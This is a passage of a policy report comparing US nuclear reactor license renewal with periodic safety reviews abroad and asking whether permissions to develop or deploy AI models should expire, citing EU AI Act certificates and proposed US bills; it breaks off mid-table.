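In 191 of the 288 passages in the middle row, the staff's wording was identical or nearly identical to the owner's. The team added these to the 159 in the last row and concluded that about 76 percent of the sample contained no substantive comment from the NRC. In the report on the Millstone plant in Connecticut, for example, the staff wrote that they had reviewed the plant's experience with thinning pipes, then repeated the owner's sentence about the fall in the number of pipe replacements.

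The team chose the sample by judgment and warned against applying the figure to other renewals. A petition that NIRS published wrongly described the figure as a share of plant renewals, when it is a share of passages. The staff explained that owners often copied text from the GALL catalogue and that the staff then copied the owners' text. Copying shows that a report is poor, but it does not prove that reviewers skipped checks, and the inspector general accepted that they might have done checks they did not describe.

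In the interviews, most reviewers said they did not search the databases in which owners record equipment problems and repairs. One said owners were responsible for reporting any experience that differed from the rest of the industry's. Another complained that the databases were too hard to learn. The inspector general's team, who had never used the databases, tried searching them at two plants. At each one they needed about five hours to learn the system and search the records of three plants, and they found several matters that reviewers should have asked about.

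The owner's 1998 renewal application for Oconee mentioned only minor, local failures of the protective coatings inside the containment building, all repaired. But the plant's database held 20 entries about degraded coatings between 1995 and 2003, eight of them from before the NRC renewed the license in May 2000, and coatings were still peeling in 2004. The NRC's inspectors had read the program documents, talked to a site engineer and concluded that the program was working as the application described. This is better evidence than the count of copied passages because the reviewers missed a problem that was easy to find. Loose paint is a safety concern because, after an accident, it can clog the screens that water passes through to reach the emergency pumps.

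The inspector general still called the renewal process "comprehensive" and made eight recommendations. Most concerned better reports, consistent checks of operating experience, and planning for inspections after renewal. One concerned a rule that barred headquarters reviewers, but not regional inspectors, from taking owners' documents away from the plant. Those reviewers had to write from notes and memory, and some broke the rule. According to a filing by the state of Vermont in an NRC case, the staff responded in October 2007 with corrective actions, most of which they would not finish until April or September 2008.

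In their formal comments, the staff disputed only the finding about the backfit rule. In November 2006 they had started asking applicants with a certain type of steel containment for a program covering the parts that workers could not reach. They had not formally evaluated whether plants with already renewed licenses also needed the program. The inspector general argued that applicants already held operating licenses, so the backfit rule protected them and the staff had to justify each new demand. The staff relied on a 1995 Commission statement that the rule did not apply to renewal applicants.

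The inspector general had found a real inconsistency, but applying the backfit rule to applicants could have weakened reviews by discouraging new demands. The more important safety question was whether the 48 reactors with licenses renewed by April 2007 should also have the new program.

### Checks after approval

A renewed license often depends on programs that the owner has promised but not yet written. The inspector general pointed out that these programs never get the technical review that existing ones get, so inspections around the start of the renewal period are the main check on them. In early 2007, two years before the first of these inspections, the NRC had not settled how many programs inspectors should sample. At one meeting, an NRC manager told owners that they had until the last day of the old license to meet their commitments, but another said they should finish two years earlier.

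The staff later audited three plants running past forty years and found the promised programs in place but poorly documented. That is reassuring evidence that owners do what they promise, but three plants are a small sample.

The inspector general also examined the NRC's ordinary oversight of pumps, motors and other active parts, which renewal leaves out. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plants and Nuclear Excuses* quotes the October 2013 audit, which called the agency's approach to aging in these parts "not focused or coordinated." The NRC had never systematically worked out what such oversight needed. It had excluded active parts from renewal in 1995 because it trusted the same oversight that the audit criticized, though this does not show that the parts were failing dangerously.

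### Yankee Rowe

The Office of Technology Assessment reported that work toward renewing Yankee Rowe's license drew attention to its brittle reactor vessel. The plant's owner calculated that the vessel would last until at least 2020. In May 1990 NRC staff began asking for the evidence and did not believe the answers.

*Yankee Rowe Reactor Pressure Vessel Integrity* (1990), a letter the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wrote that September, described the dispute. The staff had recently learned that parts of the vessel might be well over the limit for thermal shock. Their estimate of the damage differed from the owner's by about 150°F. The water entering this reactor was about 50°F cooler than at other plants, and steel becomes brittle faster when neutrons strike it at lower temperatures. Nobody had inspected the most exposed part of the vessel for flaws because equipment inside was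 in the way. The committee accepted one more fuel cycle but called long-term operation with such large uncertainties "unacceptable."

The owner had little evidence to settle the matter. According to Lochbaum's *Yankee Rowe and Reactor Vessel Safety* (2018), it had stopped testing samples of vessel steel in 1965, after vibration broke two of them loose. It didn't know how much copper the welds contained and assumed they matched the welds in a Belgian reactor. The NRC's *Reactor Vessel Structural Integrity* (1992), a letter to the owners of all other plants, adds that Yankee Rowe therefore had no testing program when a rule requiring one took effect in July 1983.

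An inspector could have found all of this without a renewal. The missing program alone should have raised questions in 1983, but the staff did not press the owner about the vessel until about seven years later. Yankee Rowe is good evidence that ordinary oversight can miss a serious gap in a plant's records until someone has to calculate how long a part will last.

In July 1991 the NRC told a local resident that its decision about further operation would be "totally independent" of renewal, for which the owner had not yet applied. This is compatible with the other accounts, because renewal work helped to raise the question and the NRC then dealt with it under the existing license. Nuclear Engineering International's *How Calvert Cliffs is dealing with the PV embrittlement issue* describes the problem as beginning with relicensing and growing into an operating problem.

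In June 1991, the Union of Concerned Scientists and a local group petitioned for the immediate shutdown of Yankee Rowe. The NRC refused but said that the reactor could not run past April 15, 1992, unless the owner resolved the uncertainties about its vessel. On September 30, NRC staff recommended closing the reactor until they were satisfied about the vessel. The owner shut it down the next day, before the Commission could meet (NRC 1991). The staff's concern about Yankee Rowe also led to the 1992 letter, which required other owners to show that they were following the rules on vessels.

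*Overview and Policy Issues*, the opening chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1993 study, reports that early renewal work also drew attention to metal fatigue and to the ability of electrical equipment to survive an accident. Researchers already knew about both, as they did about brittle vessels, but renewal made owners and the NRC apply that knowledge to particular plants. The same chapter warns against relying on renewal for this, because the owners of the plants with the worst aging may be the least likely to apply.

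### Seabrook

At Seabrook, an alkali-silica reaction damaged the concrete. When water is present, silica in the stone reacts with alkalis in the cement to form a gel that swells and cracks the concrete. No American nuclear plant had reported this reaction before.

The evidence that renewal led to the discovery is fairly strong. According to an older version of the NRC's page on Seabrook, someone realized in 2009, "during the Seabrook License Renewal process," that the plant needed to find out how aggressively its groundwater attacked concrete. Tests confirmed the reaction in August 2010. *ASR Cracks at Seabrook Generate Series of Tests*, in the construction trade publication ENR, reports that the owner, NextEra, first detected the reaction in an electrical tunnel in June 2009 during inspections for renewal. The NRC's current page gives the same year but no longer mentions renewal.

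It makes sense that preparing for renewal would expose this problem, because the owner has to identify what surrounds each part, including any groundwater around a basement wall. The damage also mattered to Seabrook's current operation, since its first license had about twenty years left. NextEra, rather than the NRC's reviewers, found the damage while preparing the application.

Much of the follow-up then came through ordinary oversight. The NRC warned other owners in 2011, obtained written commitments from NextEra in 2012 and sent specialist inspectors about every six months. The inspectors documented cracks and shifting walls. In 2016 they cited NextEra for twice failing to assess promptly whether affected structures could still perform their functions. NextEra made those assessments only after the inspectors pressed it.

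The renewal review also put pressure on NextEra, because NRC staff would not finish it until the company had an adequate program for the concrete. The application, filed in May 2010, therefore stayed open until March 2019. During those years, NextEra paid for large-scale tests at the University of Texas and installed instruments in more than 40 places to measure how much the walls were expanding. The NRC might have obtained the same results through enforcement, but in the renewal review it did not have to prove that the plant was unsafe.

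In April 2022, three years after the renewal, NRC staff told the advisory committee that routine inspections had found the monitoring in NextEra's approved program inadequate to account for future damage. The renewal review had missed this weakness, although preparation for renewal had uncovered an earlier problem that routine monitoring missed.

### Discoveries outside renewal

Workers found the hole in Davis-Besse's reactor vessel lid in March 2002, more than eight years before its owner applied for renewal. The nozzle cracks at Oconee had prompted the inspection, so continuing oversight exposed the damage, though late.

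An earlier renewal review might not have done better. The owner could have applied for renewal from 1997, and a reviewer who searched the plant's repair records might have wondered why the air coolers kept filling with boric acid. But the reviewers the inspector general interviewed several years later rarely searched such records. An earlier reviewer would probably have read a description of the boric acid program, which looked sound on paper.

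In 2011, while the NRC was reviewing Davis-Besse's renewal application, contractors cut through the concrete building around the containment to bring in a new vessel lid and found cracks in the building's wall. Neither the application nor routine inspection had revealed them.

The response to the Fukushima accident of March 2011 shows that oversight can impose changes on every plant at once, which renewal cannot. A year after the accident, the NRC ordered the owners of all operating reactors to obtain portable equipment for a long loss of power and better gauges for their spent-fuel pools. It also ordered stronger vents at some boiling-water reactors and made owners re-examine their flood and earthquake hazards. The orders applied regardless of the date on a plant's license. Renewal would have taken decades to reach every plant and would have missed those that closed first.

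The orders are weaker evidence that oversight finds problems by itself, because a disaster in Japan prompted them. By the day of the accident, the NRC had renewed the licenses of 62 reactors without reconsidering their flood hazards, since the renewal safety review excludes them. In a wider review, the NRC might have examined floods sooner.

The same is true of Thermo-Lag, a fire-resistant material. Several owners told the NRC they doubted it in the early 1980s, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, but the agency did not investigate until the early 1990s. By then about 84 plants were using it. A review of aging checks whether a fire barrier has deteriorated, but not whether it would have worked when new.

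### One hundred approvals and no refusals

The NRC's *Status of Initial License Renewal Applications and Industry Initiatives*, a web page dated January 2026, lists every first renewal. With Diablo Canyon's two reactors, which followed in April, the totals are:

| Outcome of first renewal applications | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Approved | 100 |
| Withdrawn, and the plant closed | 1 |
| Withdrawn, then filed again and approved (included in the 100) | 2 |
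| Refused | 0 |

The page has no category for applications that the staff returned as incomplete, so it doesn't show how often that happened. By June 2026, 25 of the 100 approved reactors had also received second renewals. Among those, the Commission came closest to refusing in 2022, when it temporarily shortened the license terms at Turkey Point and Peach Bottom over the environmental analysis.

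There are at least two innocent explanations for an approval rate of almost 100 percent. One is that owners fix problems before they apply. Calvert Cliffs, in Maryland, became the first plant to win renewal, in March 2000. In the early 1990s its owner had calculated that one weld in Unit 1's vessel would exceed the thermal shock limit by 1999. The owner had already rearranged the fuel to reduce the neutrons reaching the vessel wall. It then obtained test results from another plant's vessel, made with the same welding wire, and bought pieces of the barely used vessel at Shoreham, in New York, to study its welds. The NRC concluded from these measurements that the weld would stay below the limit for sixty years.

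This was serious work, but renewal was only one reason for it. The weld would have reached the limit fifteen years before the first license expired, so the owner had to act even without renewal. Renewal gave the owner a reason to plan for sixty years of operation instead of forty.

The other innocent explanation is that owners of weak plants withdraw their applications or never apply. Crystal River 3, in Florida, closed after its containment wall cracked during construction work, and its owner withdrew the renewal application the day after announcing the closure. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment listed 46 reactors whose licenses would expire by 2015. Forty of them (87 percent) later received renewals, and the other six closed in the 1990s without applying. Some of the six may have closed for reasons that had little to do with aging.

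The review may also be too easy. Oconee's coatings support this, and so does the difference in spending. In 2007 the inspector general estimated that an application cost about $20 million to prepare and about $4 million for the NRC to review. Most of the search for problems therefore happens before the NRC sees the application, and the review depends heavily on how honestly and thoroughly the owner has looked. But the staff can keep asking questions until an application is good enough, as they did at Seabrook. A regulator that works this way may never need to refuse anyone, so the number of refusals is a poor measure of how strict it is.

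All three explanations could be partly true. Better records would help to tell how much each one matters:

| Explanation | What the evidence should show |
|---|---|
| Owners repair first | More repairs to pipes, walls and vessels shortly before an application than at similar plants that are not applying |
| Weak plants drop out | Worse or more expensive aging problems at plants that closed without applying than at those that applied |
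| The review is too easy | Serious problems that a second, independent team finds in applications already approved, or failures after approval in parts that the review had covered |

The NRC could run the independent review on a small random sample of plants, giving the second team full access to their repair records. It would also need to record who first found each problem. Otherwise a repair made during renewal might count as the review's success even if an ordinary inspection had prompted it.

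Owners apply for renewal at very different times, which allows another test. The owner of the Clinton plant in Illinois applied about three years before its license was due to expire, while the owner of the McGuire plant in North Carolina applied more than twenty years ahead. If preparing for renewal exposes hidden damage, owners should find more new aging problems while they prepare their applications, whatever the plant's age. The comparison would be imperfect because owners choose when to apply and may wait until a plant is in good condition. But they already have much of the data in the databases that the inspector general's team learned to search in an afternoon.

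## Countries that review the whole plant at intervals

In the United States, only owners who apply for renewal face a renewal review, and that review is mostly about aging. Most other countries with nuclear plants set no end date for the license, according to Chopra, Diercks and colleagues (2013) in *Evaluation and Analysis of A Few International Periodic Safety Review Summary Reports*, a study Argonne National Laboratory did for the NRC. These countries instead make every owner re-examine the whole plant about once every ten years, in what is called a periodic safety review.

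### How a periodic safety review works

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes safety standards for its member states, describes the method in its 2013 guide *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (SSG-25). Regulators are meant to use these reviews in addition to ordinary inspections and special reviews after accidents. The IAEA chose an interval of ten years between reviews because much is likely to change in that time. Standards and scientific knowledge advance, small modifications add up, experienced staff leave, and towns or factories may grow up near the plant.

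The review has four phases:

1. The owner and the regulator agree on the scope, the standards to use and a cut-off date, after which the review ignores new standards and information.
2. The owner compares the plant with current standards and good practice under fourteen headings, called safety factors. It records strengths and "deviations," then weighs them together in a global assessment and proposes improvements.
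3. The regulator checks the report, decides whether the plant's licensing basis is still valid, and may ask for more.
4. The two sides settle a schedule for the improvements.

The global assessment matters because weaknesses that are acceptable separately may be dangerous together. Suppose the owner of a riverside plant finds that its flood wall is slightly lower than a new plant's would be, that few operators are on duty at night, and that relief crews would depend on a road that also floods. Three specialists might each accept the weakness in their own field, but someone still has to consider whether the night shift could cope alone during a flood. In an American renewal review, the NRC would check how the owner was maintaining the wall's concrete, but not whether the wall was high enough.

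An old plant does not have to meet every modern standard to pass the review. The owner can drop an improvement that is not "reasonable and practicable," but must then justify running the plant without it. If the risk is unacceptable, the owner must stop the affected operations until it fixes the problem or puts adequate interim measures in place. This test is much less strict than the new-plant standard in the petitions that the NRC denied in 2006.

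The fourteen factors compare with an American renewal review as follows. Where the answer is no, the NRC relies on continuing oversight.

| Safety factor | Does an American renewal review cover it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Plant design | No |
| 2. Actual condition of equipment | Partly, for passive, long-lived parts |
| 3. Equipment qualification (evidence that equipment will work in an accident) | Partly, where the evidence assumed a fixed life |
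| 4. Aging | Yes for passive, long-lived parts; no for active ones |
| 5. Deterministic safety analysis (how the plant copes with a set list of accidents) | Only calculations that assumed a fixed life |
| 6. Probabilistic safety assessment | Not in the safety review, though the environmental review uses estimates of accident risk |
| 7. Hazard analysis, such as floods and earthquakes | No |
| 8. Safety performance | No |
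| 9. Experience from other plants, and research | Only where it concerns aging |
| 10. Organization, management and safety culture | No |
| 11. Procedures | Only those for managing aging |
| 12. Human factors, such as staffing and training | No |
| 13. Emergency planning | No |
| 14. Radiological impact on the environment | In the environmental review, largely through generic findings |

EPRI's industry reference page, *Periodic Safety Reviews (PSRs)*, lists factors 2, 3 and 4 as those where a periodic review could repeat work already done to prepare for long-term operation. The American review may well be more thorough on these subjects. The IAEA advises owners to add time-limited calculations to the aging factor when they want to run a plant past its original life, whereas Part 54 always requires those calculations. Both kinds of review usually omit security, which the IAEA leaves out for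 reasons of secrecy.

A draft revision of the guide, the IAEA's *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants*, keeps the fourteen factors and the ten-year interval. It adds two reasons for the interval: lessons from major accidents elsewhere and new information about hazards.

### France

The French government authorizes a reactor for an unlimited time, and a review every ten years sets the conditions for operating it for the next ten. The fourth review is the most important, because engineers designed many parts for forty years of operation. On February 23, 2021, the regulator, ASN, ruled that the country's 900-megawatt reactors could run for ten more years after their fourth reviews if their owner made the improvements it had planned and others that ASN required (ASN, 2021).

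The owner is EDF, the state-controlled company that runs all of France's power reactors. EDF told investors in its *Universal Registration Document 2020* that the work would bring these reactors "as close as possible" to the safety level of the EPR, its newest design. That was a demanding standard because the 900-megawatt reactors are decades older. They entered service between 1977 and 1988, and the first French EPR reached the grid in December 2024, according to World Nuclear News' *French regulator says 1300 MW units can operate beyond 40 years*.

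The changes include extra means of cooling the reactor and the spent-fuel pool after an extreme earthquake or flood. EDF is also altering the space under the reactor vessel so that melted fuel would spread out and cool there instead of melting through the concrete base. An aging review would not lead to either change, because neither replaces a worn part.

The cost of the review is hard to separate from EDF's other spending. In 2020 the company estimated its entire refurbishment program for 2014 to 2025 at about €49 billion, but this figure also covers newer reactors and the replacement of worn equipment. A shortage of labor may limit the work as much as a shortage of money. World Nuclear News' *French regulator approves 50-year operation of 900 MWe reactors* reports that ASN ordered EDF to publish an annual account of whether it and its contractors had the industrial capacity to finish on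 time. ASN's president called the objectives "particularly ambitious."

The process was also slow. The preamble to ASN's 2021 resolution cites a planning file that EDF wrote in January 2014 for the review. Tricastin 1 was the first of these reactors to have its fourth ten-year inspection. It shut down in June 2019 and restarted that December, fourteen months before ASN settled the conditions for the group. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it received its own permission to run beyond forty years only in 2023. A French reactor can therefore run for years while its review is unfinished, much as an American one can under timely renewal.

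France has some advantages in reviewing whole plants. EDF owns 32 reactors of roughly the same design, so it and the regulator could settle most questions once and then hold a public inquiry on the measures for each reactor. An American version would have to cover many owners and designs.

### Canada

Canada combines a fixed term with periodic reviews. To renew a license, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) must find that the owner is qualified and will adequately protect people, the environment and national security. In the CNSC's *Record of Decision* (2025) on the four-reactor Darlington plant in Ontario, a three-member panel reviewed fourteen "safety and control areas." This Canadian list differs from the IAEA's and includes management, staffing, design, emergency planning and security.

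The panel heard a much wider range of people and subjects than an American licensing board would. It took submissions from 79 intervenors, 23 of whom spoke, and the CNSC offered eight applicants up to C$143,719 in total to help them take part. The panel refused one intervenor's request to exclude companies that stood to profit from the renewal, because it wants to hear from anyone with an interest or relevant knowledge. The panel asked about recruitment over three decades, complacency, and whether changes in Lake Ontario might force the plant to build cooling towers.

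The owner, Ontario Power Generation (OPG), requested a thirty-year license, and the CNSC's staff supported the request. Darlington's previous license had lasted just under ten years, a term that one intervenor, the Saugeen Ojibway Nation, described as the current standard for such plants. Other intervenors suggested terms from three to twenty years. On September 24, 2025, the panel granted twenty years. OPG's *Our nuclear operating licences* calls this the longest operating license ever granted to a Canadian nuclear plant.

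The CNSC's staff supported a thirty-year license with much the same arguments that the NRC makes for forty-year renewals. They said that inspectors would do the same work whatever the term, and that the panel could suspend or revoke the license at any time. They also argued, as the NRC cannot, that OPG would still have to complete a periodic safety review every ten years and carry out the resulting improvements.

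The panel agreed that thirty years would be acceptable on technical and regulatory grounds. It chose twenty partly because the Michi Saagiig Nations, on whose traditional territory the plant stands, had asked for no more than that. They count a generation as twenty years and said that a thirty-year license would affect three generations instead of two. The panel also thought the public needed time to adjust to longer licenses. It ordered OPG to hold two public meetings near the plant during the term, each following a review such as the periodic one, to report in full on the plant's performance.

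At Darlington, the expiry date now serves mainly to make the owner answer to the public, while the technical reassessment follows its own ten-year schedule. This seems better than using one date for both purposes. But it gives opponents less leverage, because OPG needs a decision from the panel at a renewal and needs nothing from it at a public update.

The wide hearing's effect on the plant is harder to judge. The main new condition in the license concerns engagement with Indigenous communities. OPG reported that design changes had cut the estimated frequency of core damage from faults inside the plant by 26 percent, but those changes were part of a refurbishment it needed anyway to replace worn reactor parts. Some technical questions also stayed open. When the panel held its hearing, OPG and the CNSC's staff were still working toward agreement on how to model the sudden break of a large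 cooling pipe.

### Japan

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan limited reactors to forty years, with one possible extension of up to twenty. It also made owners meet new safety standards before restarting their reactors, and many stayed shut for a decade or more. The time spent shut counted toward the limit, so owners lost years of permitted operation.

New rules took effect in Japan on June 6, 2025. The maximum is still sixty years, but an owner may now exclude time when the reactor was shut for reasons beyond the owner's control, according to *Promulgation of Ministerial Ordinance Partially Revising the Regulations for Enforcement* (2025), an announcement by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. A reactor shut for twelve years for such reasons could run until seventy-two years after it started.

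The ministry now decides on extensions, mainly on energy policy grounds. According to a summary of the bill by the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, an extension must help to secure the electricity supply and the shift to cleaner energy, and the owner must improve its voluntary safety measures. Under separate safety rules, at year thirty and every ten years after that, the owner must assess how the plant is deteriorating and get the Nuclear Regulation Authority's approval for a long-term management plan. Yomiuri's *Japan's Nuclear Policy Marks Dramatic Shift With New Law* reports that after year sixty these checks must include additional inspections based on the latest knowledge.

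The new way of counting makes sense for only some kinds of aging. A vessel does not become more brittle when no neutrons are striking it, and a nozzle that isn't heating and cooling uses up none of its allowed cycles. But concrete and cable insulation can keep deteriorating while a plant is shut down. The plant's design also becomes more dated, as do the earthquake and flood estimates behind it. The sixty-year figure is now a poor guide to a reactor's condition, and the case for letting old reactors run depends on the checks made every ten years.

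Those checks focus on deterioration, so they are closer to an American renewal review than to a review of the IAEA's fourteen factors. Japan made its widest reassessment of existing plants once, after a disaster. It has not yet applied its rules for operation past sixty years to any reactor. The first will probably be Takahama 1, which started in 1974. Takahama 2 passed fifty years in November 2025, when six restarted reactors were more than forty years old, according to JAIF.

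### The American claim of equivalence

In 2010 the IAEA sent a team of twenty foreign experts to examine American nuclear regulation. *Periodic Safety Review*, a paper the NRC wrote for the visit, argues that the United States achieves the purposes of periodic reviews by other means. According to the paper, the NRC's Reactor Oversight Process addresses all fourteen factors, and license renewal handles much of aging. The paper also cites the warnings the agency has issued to owners and the new requirements it has imposed.

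The IAEA accepts this kind of arrangement in principle. According to its guide, a continuous program can "achieve the same outcomes" if its scope, frequency, depth and rigor are sufficient, and it spares owners from making many changes at once. But the program must meet the same objectives, including determining how far the plant conforms to current standards.

According to the NRC's own paper, the Commission rejected a review against current standards when it wrote the renewal rule, and the Atomic Energy Act does not require the agency to keep improving the level of protection. The NRC does share the goal of comparing plants with modern standards and finding improvements worth their cost, according to EPRI's summary. But it works on one problem at a time, usually after an event or new research has drawn attention to it. Since the Systematic Evaluation Program, which covered only ten plants,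 the agency has had no routine for listing all the ways a particular old plant falls short of a new one.

Matching the fourteen factors to inspection areas doesn't fill this gap. An inspector may cover severe weather by confirming that a plant has procedures for it and follows them. In a periodic review, reviewers would also check whether the procedures are as good as those at the best plants and whether the weather assumptions behind them are still right.

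The NRC's examples do show the strengths of continuous oversight. After a circuit breaker fault led to an automatic reactor shutdown on March 28, 2010, the agency warned other owners on April 14. A review held every ten years could not act that fast. When low-voltage cables began to fail in harsh conditions elsewhere, the staff moved to extend the standard cable program to them. But two of the larger examples, the 1981 fire protection rules and a rule on reactors that fail to shut down, followed a serious fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama and two shutdown failures at Salem in New Jersey. A review that looked for such weaknesses might have found them before an accident, though nobody can be sure.

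The visiting experts' suggestion that the NRC learn from foreign reviews led to the Argonne study. Its team read fourteen assessments by regulators in nine countries, including one of Britain's Sizewell B. Many of the problems were familiar from American plants, as expected, since most of these countries base their rules partly on American ones. The team also found problems that were "not commonly reported for U.S. plants," and picked out examples for the NRC to consider in future guidance. This is only moderate evidence against the NRC, because some of those problems may be rare in the United States, though American plants may also have them without their owners looking for them.

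France's fourth review is a stronger test because the 900-megawatt reactors derive from an American design by Westinghouse. Chopra and colleagues compared their operating history with that of a similar American plant. EDF has to prepare the French reactors for melted fuel under the vessel, but the NRC has not required the same change at American pressurized-water reactors of that generation. So the two systems produce different upgrades even on closely related reactors.

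The two approaches might still produce similar levels of risk. The French change would help only in an accident that is already very unlikely, and the NRC could reasonably conclude that it costs too much for the safety it adds. Such accidents are also too rare for a useful comparison of the two countries' records. The NRC can defend its approach as safe enough, but the claim that it gives the same results as a periodic review is not convincing.

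Periodic reviews can also fail. Japanese plant owners had reviewed safety every ten years since the 1990s, and in February 2011 the regulator at the time approved ten more years of operation for the oldest reactor at Fukushima Daiichi. The tsunami struck the following month. Including natural hazards in a review does little good if the reviewers accept an old estimate of how high the water can rise.

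### Costs, and problems that wait

The IAEA expects a review to take up to three years, though later ones should be quicker. The owner does most of the work, so it is partly judging itself. For this reason the guide calls for the global assessment to include some people who did not work on the separate factors, and suggests outside consultants for parts of the review of human factors. A regulator still has to check the result, and would be tempted to repeat the owner's words, as the NRC's inspector general found had happened in renewal reports.

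A fixed interval can also delay improvements. Information that arrives after a review's cut-off date may not be considered until the next review, and a large group of reactors cannot all be improved at the same time. The youngest French 900-megawatt reactor entered service in 1988, so it reaches forty years in 2028, seven years after ASN decided what the group needed. An owner might also put off a costly repair by promising to consider it in the coming review. The IAEA warns, however, that an interval longer than ten years could delay the discovery of important problems and mean losing the knowledge of people who worked on the previous review.

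Regulators can reduce the delay by continuing to act between reviews. In 2023, OPG found a safety problem at its Pickering plant and used a separate procedure to deal with it at Darlington, without waiting for a review or a renewal. France and Canada both have inspectors and can intervene at any time, so they combine periodic reviews with continuous oversight.

The United States could add a periodic review without copying all of SSG-25. American renewals already examine the aging of passive parts in detail, and repeating that work every ten years would add little. A review every ten years would be more useful if it compared plants with current standards on the subjects that renewal omits, starting with natural hazards, emergency planning and the original design. Owners of similar plants could share some of the analysis, as the IAEA allows.

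## Whether permission to develop or deploy AI should expire

A reactor license covers one machine in one place, so it is clear what has to stop when the license expires. This is less clear for an AI authorization, meaning any official permission, certificate or license that someone needs to train, release or use an AI system. An authorization could cover a company, a training run, a finished model or a particular use of a model, and its expiry would stop something different in each case.

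### What an end date would stop

| What the government approves | What expiry would stop | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| A developer | New training and releases, and perhaps the company's existing services | Copies of its models that other people hold |
| A training run | Training still unfinished on that date | Use of any model the run has already produced |
| A model | The developer's public service, and its internal use if the approval covers that | Copies on other people's computers |
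| A use, such as reading X-rays | That use | Other uses of the same model |

A developer's license would depend largely on the company's competence and security. Those usually change slowly, so the license could reasonably last for years. Its expiry would also be the least selective of the four, because it could shut down a company's safe models along with its dangerous ones.

An end date does little to limit a training run, because a run takes weeks or months and a date several years away would pass long after the model existed. A short term could still keep a company from holding an unused approval while its security plans went out of date. A limit on computing power would probably do more, if it also counted later training. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's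 *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this total includes the original run and any later substantial modification.

Expiry is hardest to apply to the approval of a model. A model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can withdraw the model by turning off the service, but once it publishes them, anyone can download a copy and run it independently. A government could order websites to remove the file and forbid banks or hospitals to use it, but it could not find every private copy. The same is true of stolen weights. Publication is therefore permanent in practice, and reviewers should judge it that way, whatever expiry date the approval carries.

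An end date works better for permission to use an AI model, even when its weights are public, because a regulator can find a user, such as a hospital, and inspect what it does with the model.

### Certificates under the EU's AI Act

The European Union already puts end dates on some AI certificates. These are issued by "notified bodies," organizations that EU countries designate to check products against EU rules. The European Commission's *Article 44*, the section of the AI Act on certificates, limits them to five years for systems under Annex I, which covers AI in products such as toys, elevators and medical devices. The limit is four years for systems under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification.

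The provider, usually the company that sells the system, can ask for extensions of up to the same length. Each extension requires a reassessment under the applicable procedures, and Article 44 does not limit the number of extensions. The reassessment is not restricted to one kind of problem, whereas the review for an American reactor renewal deals mostly with aging.

But few AI systems will have a certificate to renew. Providers of most Annex III systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring, check their own compliance without a notified body. Biometric systems are the main exception, though their providers can usually do the same if they follow the EU's official technical standards. For Annex I products, the assessment required by existing product law also covers the AI. The general-purpose models behind chatbots need no certificate, although their developers have other duties under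 the Act.

In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules for these high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for Annex III, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for Annex I. A four-year certificate that began on December 2, 2027 would not come up for renewal until December 2031, so nobody will know for some time whether these reassessments find much.

In the EU, a notified body can also suspend or withdraw a certificate before it expires if the system stops meeting the requirements, and a provider needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. Expiry would not necessarily end a system's use, because EU product law mostly controls what companies put on the market. A hospital could probably keep using a scanner that it bought while the certificate was valid.

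### Security authorizations in the US government

American federal agencies have been moving away from fixed-term authorizations for their own computer systems. Before an agency puts a system into use, a senior official must accept its security risks in writing, a step called authorization to operate. A White House policy, Circular A-130, long required agencies to repeat this step at least every three years. By 2011 the White House budget office was telling agencies to replace that cycle with continuous monitoring and "ongoing authorization."

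The government moved away from fixed three-year authorizations because software, staff and attackers all change faster than that, so a thick security report soon became a poor guide to the system it described. Under guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a system can receive an ongoing authorization, which has no expiry date, only if it has passed a full review and the agency has a working program to monitor the system's security controls. An official then reconsiders the risk at set intervals and after events such as a significant change to the system or news of a new threat. Agencies have made the switch unevenly, and many systems still have three-year authorizations.

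This is probably the best precedent for AI, because models change more like software than like reactors. It also shows that a regulator needs dependable monitoring before it gives up an expiry date. An automatic scan can detect that a server lacks a security update, but no equally dependable test can show whether a model would deceive its operators or help someone plan an attack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, warns that the evaluation methods, the measures of loss of control and the pool of certified assessors "do not yet exist" and will take years to build. That weakens the case for relying on monitoring, though a renewal review would need the same methods and assessors.

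### What the American proposals provide

No federal statute yet requires a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws impose continuing duties on developers but don't require a permit that could expire.

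Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would come closest to reactor licensing. Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement of the bill on December 3, 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the bill as creating a full licensing regime in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. The paper's comparison of the three main federal bills mentions no term, renewal or reopening clause for that approval. If the approval has no end date, a model that passes in 2027 would stay approved until the government acted against it.

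The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The government could also make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, which would be a continuing condition on development rather than an expiry date. The announcement from Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), does not mention an expiry date either. It describes rules "built to adapt as the technology changes," but not whether a model that passed under the old standard would have to meet the new one. The NRC settles that question for reactors with its backfit rule. An AI regulator would also need to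 settle it, and an expiry date would be a way to do so.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills. Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first version, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. The licenses in the July version are for independent verification organizations, the outside bodies that would assess the largest developers. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) mixes dates and events:

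| Subject | When someone has to look at it again |
|---|---|
| The developer's safety framework | At least once a year; the developer must also publish its reasons within 30 days of a significant change |
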